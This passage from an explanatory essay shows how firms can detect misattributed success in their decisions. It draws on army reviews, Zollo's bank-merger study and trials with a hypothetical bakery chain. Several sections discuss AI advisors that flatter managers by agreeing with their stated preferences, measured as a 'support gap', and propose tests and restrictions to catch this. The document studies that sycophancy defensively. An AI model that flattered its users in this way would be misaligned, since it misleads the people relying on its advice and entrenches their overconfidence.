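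The new guidance does not require anyone to apply this to AI advisors. It expressly excludes generative AI, which writes text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of generative and agentic AI in a separate framework for its examiners. The OCC calls these technologies "Super Intelligence," after an executive order of 2 October. One of the framework's sixteen components includes independent challenge. Under the framework, the strength of controls depends on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A bakery could do the same by reserving its most independent reviewers for decisions about leases and allergens.

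The Federal Reserve guidance describes how banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which is also a way to check any expert judgment the model relies on. The bakery's reviewers could easily do something similar by recording how the AI's forecast compared with the managers' own, so that each review also adds to the advisor's record.

### Ritual, blame and unused lessons

The Army's own reviews often revert to lectures. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) describes researchers' observations of forty reviews of small units at a training centre in Louisiana. Some reviews were excellent, but many of even the most skilled leaders gave so much information that there was little discussion. Some leaders relied too heavily on prepared slides and seemed to feel they had to cover everything on them. The report also describes earlier research in which only a quarter of taped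 reviews showed high participation, and a study of six sessions in which leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions. Participation was highest where the leader asked the most questions.

These leaders had training, written instructions and a rule against lecturing, so a firm with none of these should expect to do worse. An AI-written summary handed out at the start could have the same effect as the slides, by giving the group a finished explanation to approve. An AI tool can safely prepare a table of forecasts and results if someone checks the figures, but it should not write the paragraph on causes before the meeting.

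If a firm's records show that everyone writes the same cause every time, or that no review in a year led to a change, the reviews have probably become a formality. Holding fewer of them may help. If five people spend 45 minutes reviewing each of twenty launches a year, the reviews take 75 person-hours. The chain could review every lease and half of the launches, choosing the launches at random before their results are known so that it doesn't review only the disappointments.

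Blame also damages reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals in which people who expected to be punished became defensive and shared less information. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US health research agency, advises medical teams to reinforce what went well and avoid assigning failure to any individual. So the bakery's managers should keep reviews out of appraisals, but they still have to be able to say that a forecast was poor, or they will learn nothing from it.

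AI advisors give managers a new way to avoid blame. A manager can say, perhaps truthfully, that the AI recommended the site, and could end up blaming the AI for failures while taking credit for successes. The log limits this by showing what the director thought before she asked the AI. If she already favoured Riverside, the AI's bad advice is at best half of the explanation for the failure.

Even a good review is wasted if nobody uses it. Salter and Klein reproduce a comparison by the consultants Darling and Parry, in which a typical company review produces a report with recommendations, while an Army review produces a plan that the participants carry out themselves. One Army handbook suggests spending a quarter of the time on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix the problem. A firm may need longer on the cause, since it has no equivalent of the numbered helmets that show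 soldiers who hit what.

Each review should end with one or two changes, a person responsible for each, and a date for checking them. If a change becomes a rule, the rule should link to the review so that newcomers can find the reasons and the doubts. The chain's launch checklist might include a rule that hot products start in four shops, with the breakfast roll as the reason, a note that the evidence came from six late ovens, and a date for reconsidering it.

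## Testing years of decisions for misattributed success

Even if a review explains one result well, managers can still misjudge the pattern across many. Suppose the bakery chain's managers credit themselves with ten successful launches, six of which would have succeeded in that market anyway. A single review is unlikely to reveal this, but the chain can look for the error by comparing what managers believed about their past decisions with how their next ones turned out. The management scholar Maurizio Zollo worked out a way to do this using bank mergers.

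### What bankers believed about their mergers

In *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005), Zollo argued that experience builds both competence and confidence in that competence, but at different speeds. A firm is in a confidence trap when its confidence grows faster, and is learning humbly when its competence does. His example of humble learning is Intel, whose managers weren't sure why their chip factories worked so well and copied them exactly, down to the colour of the walls.

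Confidence traps are most likely where a firm can't easily measure how well it did. After one bank absorbs another, the acquired bank no longer has separate accounts, so managers may judge their skill at mergers by how many they have completed. Banc One, for example, had converted the computer systems of many banks it bought. In Colorado, it used its usual routines on a bank that was already halfway through moving to a different system, and a long period of instability followed.

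In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies. Of the 51 that replied, 29 had made enough mergers and given complete enough answers for the main analysis, which covered 167 mergers from 1986 to 1995. At each bank, a manager familiar with the mergers rated them from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"). Zollo compared these ratings with abnormal stock returns, which measure how much better or worse the bank's shares did over three years than shares in companies of similar size and valuation.

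The correlation was 0.063, so the ratings and the returns were almost unrelated. Managers may have misjudged their mergers, but the returns are also a poor measure of any one merger, because a bank's share price reflects everything else the bank does over three years.

Zollo then calculated, for each merger, what share of the bank's earlier mergers its manager had rated 1 or 2. Banks with a higher share did worse on the next merger. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between counting 50% and 90% of past mergers as successes, went with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower. The link also varied between banks, as his full model shows:

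| Type of bank | Change in next return when belief in past success is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | −14 points |
| About ten more past mergers than average | −32 points |
| About four more written tools than average | +5 points |
| More varied past mergers (by one standard deviation) | 0 points |

The written tools included checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. Zollo thinks they help because managers have to spell out what they believe caused what. However, banks that write manuals may also have more careful managers, which could explain the result. He measured variety by how much the acquired banks had differed in profitability. He suggests that varied experience makes managers slower to assume that the next merger will be like the last.

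*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, the version in *Organization Science* (2009), reports the same pattern. Todesco's summary from Bocconi University, *And Now, Marchionne, Don't Yield to Superstition*, adds that the problem was worse in large companies.

Managers in the study rated all their mergers in 1996, after the later ones had happened, so the ratings may not match what they believed when they agreed to each new merger. A manager disappointed by the latest merger might remember the earlier ones more favorably. A decision log would fix this by recording what managers believed at the time of each decision. Also, if a bank made three mergers in two years, their returns overlapped, so the 167 mergers provide less evidence than 167 separate results would.

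### Running the two tests

A firm could adapt Zollo's method as follows:

1. Choose one type of decision, such as product launches.
2. At each review, have the responsible manager rate the decision from −2 to 2, and save the rating with its date.
3. Later, calculate the result from figures that don't depend on the manager's opinion, such as total sales compared with similar shops.
4. For each new decision, work out P, the share of the manager's earlier decisions rated 1 or 2 by that date, and E, the number of earlier decisions.
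5. Estimate how P and E relate to the new result, R:

R = a + b<sub>1</sub>P + b<sub>2</sub>E + b<sub>3</sub>(P × E) + controls + error.

The controls include anything else likely to affect the result, such as the size of the launch. Measuring P and E as distances from their averages helps because b<sub>1</sub> then describes a manager with average experience.

Test 1 checks whether managers who think more highly of their past decisions do worse on the next one. The firm leaves out the P × E term and checks whether b<sub>1</sub> is negative. For Test 2, the firm puts the term back and checks whether b<sub>3</sub> is negative, which would mean that the link becomes more negative with experience.

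Test 1 is weak on its own because of regression to the mean. Managers with the best records have usually had good luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't last. If the firm measures results as changes, such as sales growth or stock returns, the most successful managers can look worst in the next period, even if they are no more confident than anyone else.

Test 2 helps because luck matters less in a long record. If every launch has an even chance of success, a manager's success rate will typically be about 25 points from 50% after four launches, but only about 8 points from it after forty. So if fading luck alone explained the negative link, the link should weaken with experience. Zollo found that it grew stronger, but other explanations remain. For instance, banks that had made many mergers may have run out of good banks to buy.

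Studies of forecasters, who make more frequent decisions with clearer results, offer another way to separate overconfidence from luck. *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* found that stock analysts who had beaten the median for four quarters then became less accurate and moved further from the consensus. Fading luck could explain the loss of accuracy, but it would not by itself move their forecasts away from the consensus. HKUST (2012) describes a similar study, by Gilles Hilary and Charles Hsu, of 5,768 forecasts that managers made for their own companies. Hilary and Hsu think that after a run of accurate forecasts, managers gave too little weight to public information such as market prices. The bakery chain could check whether its managers' forecasts drift away from their colleagues' after a run of successes.

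Researchers have often studied learning by using running totals of past successes and failures to predict the next result, but this method can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied it to repeated simulations of 1,000 random results with a 1% failure rate and found strong signs of learning. Part of the reason is that the total of past failures rises only after a failure, so among results that share the same total, the failure always comes last, when the total of successes is highest. The method also seemed to show learning in real data on US liver transplants, but it showed about twice as much when random results replaced the real ones.

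In Zollo's equation, P × E is close to a running total of successes. He largely avoided the problem because his ratings came from managers and his results from the stock market. The bakery chain would have the problem if it used the same sales figures to count past successes and to judge the next launch. The paper recommends counting only failures or only successes, over a fixed number of recent decisions. The chain should also rerun the analysis several hundred times, randomly shuffling its results each time. If the shuffled data often produce an equally strong link, the original finding is not evidence of misattributed success.

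### Adding AI advice to the tests

To find out whether its AI advisor contributes to a confidence trap, a firm needs two more measures. One is A, the share of the manager's earlier decisions on which they consulted AI, either before deciding or when explaining the result. The other is D, the average support gap of the AI versions they used, counting zero for decisions without AI. The fuller equation is

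R = a + b<sub>1</sub>P + b<sub>2</sub>E + b<sub>3</sub>(P × E) + b<sub>4</sub>A + b<sub>5</sub>(P × A) + b<sub>6</sub>D + b<sub>7</sub>(P × D) + controls + error.

If b<sub>7</sub> is negative, then among managers who used AI equally often, belief in past success is more misleading for those whose advisors agreed with them more. If b<sub>5</sub> is negative and b<sub>7</sub> is close to zero, the trap is worse among AI users, but sycophancy is probably not the reason.

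Here is an invented set of 80 launches by the bakery chain's managers, ten in each of eight groups. The figures are average sales above or below target, in percent.

| Past launches | AI used in past reviews | Manager rates 40% of past launches as successes | Manager rates 80% as successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | No | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Few | Yes | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Many | No | +3 | 0 | −3 |
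| Many | Yes | +6 | −7 | −13 |

On average, managers with the higher opinion of their record do 4 points worse on the next launch, which is the pattern expected in Test 1. The gap is zero among managers with few launches and 8 points among those with many, as expected in Test 2 if there is a confidence trap. It is 0.5 points among managers who didn't use AI in reviews and 7.5 points among those who did.

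The apparent evidence that AI makes the trap worse could easily be chance. If the standard deviation of a launch's result is 15 points, the margin of error is about 7 points for Test 1 and 13 points for the other two comparisons. The chain would need about 580 launches, or 29 years at twenty a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 7-point difference between AI users and others.

The support gap can add some evidence sooner. Suppose an organization replaces an assistant that had a gap of 50 points with one that has a gap of 10. If managers who use the AI then judge their own records more accurately, but other managers do not, sycophancy becomes a more likely cause.

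### What else could produce the pattern

Managers choose when to ask an AI for advice, and this can make a harmless advisor look harmful. Suppose half of the chain's launches are routine, with a 70% chance of success, and half are difficult, with a 40% chance. If managers consult AI on 80% of the difficult launches and 20% of the routine ones, 46% of launches with AI will succeed, compared with 64% of those without. The AI would seem to cut the success rate by 18 points even if it had no effect. It could instead seem to raise the success rate if managers mostly consulted it about their favourite easy projects.

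Because the decision log includes the probability each manager gave before consulting AI, the chain can compare launches that seemed equally promising at that point. The comparison won't account for doubts a manager didn't write down.

The advisor will also change over the years. An assistant from 2027 and one from 2030 may differ in how much they know and how much they agree, so a smaller support gap will often coincide with better information. If the chain gives each update to half its regions three months before the others, it can compare the two versions in the same season.

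A changing market can also look like a confidence trap. In a boom, managers rate most of their launches as successes. If the boom then ends, the managers with the most recorded successes launch their next products in bad conditions, and Test 1 comes out negative even if no one was overconfident. The chain should compare launches made in the same season and measure sales against regional trade figures, much as Zollo measured returns against similar companies.

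### Failures missing from the records

All these tests need data that include failures. Jerker Denrell, who studies organizational behaviour, argued in 2003 that managers draw false lessons because they mostly see organizations that survived. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said they were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics, but Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

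Risky strategies are especially likely to look better than they were when records leave out failures. Suppose the bakery chain opens ten shops in unusual locations. Five take $800,000 a year, and the other five take $300,000 and close. Ten shops in ordinary locations each take $550,000. The two strategies have the same average, but a year later the surviving unusual shops average $800,000. An AI advisor that sees only the open shops could honestly recommend more unusual locations.

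Managers can also disappear from the data. If managers whose launches failed leave the chain, a director who asks the remaining managers what works will hear about methods that the departed managers may also have used.

The chain should therefore keep closed shops, abandoned launches and departed managers in its data. It should also give its AI tools access to the results of closed projects when they answer questions about what has worked. Those tools still should not have access to managers' stated preferences in the log. Even complete data won't prevent the halo effect, so it is safer to classify a launch by what the managers did, such as opening without a trial, than by how anyone later described it.

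### Four things to follow each year

A firm can look for signs of trouble without waiting decades for the regression. Here are four yearly indicators for the chain's twenty launches, with invented figures. The second has two rows because it compares failures with successes.

| Indicator | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus success rate | 75% − 70% = 5 points | 78% − 65% = 13 points | 82% − 60% = 22 points |
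| Failures blamed mainly on outside causes | 2 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
| Successes credited mainly to outside causes | 4 of 14 | 3 of 13 | 1 of 12 |
| Projects stopped after missing the target set for stopping | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Average number of options seriously considered | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

If managers' average confidence before consulting AI stays at 75% while their average confidence afterwards rises to 82%, the increase comes during the consultation. The log should also let managers answer "I don't know". In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of questions on which people suspended judgment was about 30 percentage points lower when they had AI advice. Their accuracy also fell, by 17 points when little was at stake and by 11 points when more was.

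For the second indicator, the warning sign is a growing gap between how often managers cite outside causes for failures and how often they cite them for successes. In the table, the two rates are about equal in 2027, but by 2029 managers cite outside causes for three-quarters of failures and only one in twelve successes. Someone outside the project should classify the written causes and compare them with trade figures for the same months.

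A fall in the number of projects stopped suggests that managers are excusing missed targets. The chain should also count projects that managers abandon before the agreed stopping point, because a sycophantic advisor can encourage a manager who is tired of a good project to drop it.

An option should count as seriously considered only if someone estimated its cost and its likely result. An AI model can list ten alternatives in a few seconds, so a longer list doesn't show that anyone thought about them.

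With twenty launches a year and a true success rate of 60%, chance alone can move the yearly rate by about 21 points either way, so even the jump in overconfidence from 5 to 22 points might be noise. If the chain pools three years, the margin falls to about 12 points. The chain should also compare its figures with those from before it introduced the assistant, or from teams that rarely use it.

### Randomizing who commits first

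An experiment can show what causes a difference, which yearly records can't do by themselves. The chain could randomly assign some managers to write down their own decision before consulting the AI and others to consult it first. Both groups would get the same advice, so comparing them would show whether committing to a view protects managers from being led by the AI or just makes them ignore its advice.

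Two earlier experiments suggest that either could happen. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people acted as city councillors. They decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, and wrote an essay defending the decision using seven documents of varying reliability. The essays were scored mainly on the number of valid arguments. Some participants could use GPT-4o only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

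| Time allowed | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did better with early access to the AI than with late access. People given thirty minutes did better with late access, although the differences between individual groups at that time limit could be due to chance. People who got the AI late also wrote less one-sided essays than people without it, while making about as many arguments. However, nearly a third of those with late access said they used the AI for confidence or reassurance, so a manager in the commit-first group should keep the written decision out of the prompt.

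*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible problems each. Eleven saw the AI's findings straight away, while eight made their own diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a problem, the first group also reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second. After seeing the AI's findings, the second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI.

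The bakery chain needs many more decisions than it might expect. Suppose it wants to detect an increase in the success rate from 50% to 60%. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]/(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²,

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 385 decisions per group, or 770 in all. An increase to 70% would take only 91 per group, but an increase to 55% would take 1,562.

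At thirty logged decisions a year, the chain would need about 26 years to reach 770. A firm can't test rare strategic choices this way, so it has to use smaller, more frequent decisions. For example, each of the chain's forty shop managers might decide every week how many cinnamon buns to bake for Saturday. A decision counts as a success if the shop sells at least 90% of the buns without running out before three o'clock. With forty decisions a week, the trial would take about twenty weeks.

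If the chain randomly picks half of the managers to commit first each week, bad weather will affect both groups equally, and most managers will spend time in both over the trial. If it instead puts twenty managers permanently in each group, differences between managers get mixed up with the effect of committing first. The trial would then take more than nine years, even if the results of decisions by the same manager have a correlation of only 0.05. Weekly assignment has a smaller drawback, because managers may get used to thinking first and do so even in weeks when they see the AI's answer first.

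For managers who commit to a forecast before seeing the advice, the chain can also measure how much the advice moved them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measures this as weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward a recommendation divided by the distance between their first forecast and the recommendation. In the Riverside entry, the property director moved halfway from $620,000 to the AI's $580,000, so her weight of advice was 0.5. The average in the paper's experiment was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A high weight is good only if the advice is usually more accurate than the manager's first forecast, so the chain should check this against the results.

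Buns are in some ways a poor substitute for leases, because managers see the result the same day and few have staked their reputation on a batch. The trial can still measure how often an AI leads managers to excuse their own failures. After each failed Saturday batch, the chain could randomly assign managers to write down the cause before or after discussing it with the AI. If half of all batches fail, it would take about 39 weeks to collect the 770 failures needed to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that managers blame on outside causes.

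### When to change or restrict the tool

The chain should decide in advance which findings would make it act, because managers who like the assistant will find reasons to dismiss bad results. The amount of evidence it needs should depend on how costly the change would be.

A large support gap is reason enough to change how the assistant works. The chain can have its software turn managers' statements into neutral questions without waiting for years of sales figures, because the change costs little and is easy to undo. Restricting the assistant's use requires stronger evidence. If several hundred forecasts show that managers become less accurate after consulting the AI about a particular kind of decision, the chain should stop using it for those decisions. If the bun trial shows that managers excuse more failures after talking to the AI, the chain has good reason to keep it out of reviews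 until everyone has written down a cause.

Negative results on Zollo's two tests would be a reason to write down lessons more carefully and give managers more varied experience, since both were associated with weaker confidence traps in his data. The results would justify restricting AI only if the link they showed was also stronger among managers with more sycophantic advisors.

One bad yearly indicator shouldn't trigger a restriction either. If four independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% in one year and 64% over five years. The chain could wait until two indicators have worsened for two years in a row, then run a trial to find out whether the AI is the cause.

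Making managers commit first can cost them good advice. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, Fogliato and colleagues reported these accuracy rates:

| | Saw AI straight away | Diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

When radiologists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, their accuracy was about 2 points lower if the AI was right and about 4 points higher if it was wrong. At those rates, diagnosing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, these differences could be chance, and a firm may care much more about some errors than others. Still, a rule that protects managers from a poor advisor can do harm when the advisor is good. Radiologists who had diagnosed first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed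 with the AI.

The rule didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down, but the essay experiment suggests that it could hurt managers who are short of time. If an oven breaks at five in the morning, the shop manager should ask the AI immediately. The chain could require a written view for leases and launches, where managers have days to think, and exempt urgent decisions.

A complete ban would lose whatever the assistant contributes, and managers might keep using AI anyway. When participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* saw advice from both a company AI and a personal one, they gave the company AI's advice a weight of 0.37, the personal AI's 0.28 and their own first forecast 0.35. If managers value their own AI's advice nearly as much as the company's, they might respond to a ban by switching to private accounts, where the chain would have no record of the prompts and no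 way to measure the support gap.

The chain can also test the decision to impose a restriction. It could start with half its regions, write down what it expects to happen to forecasts and sales, and set a date for lifting the restriction if the other regions do better.
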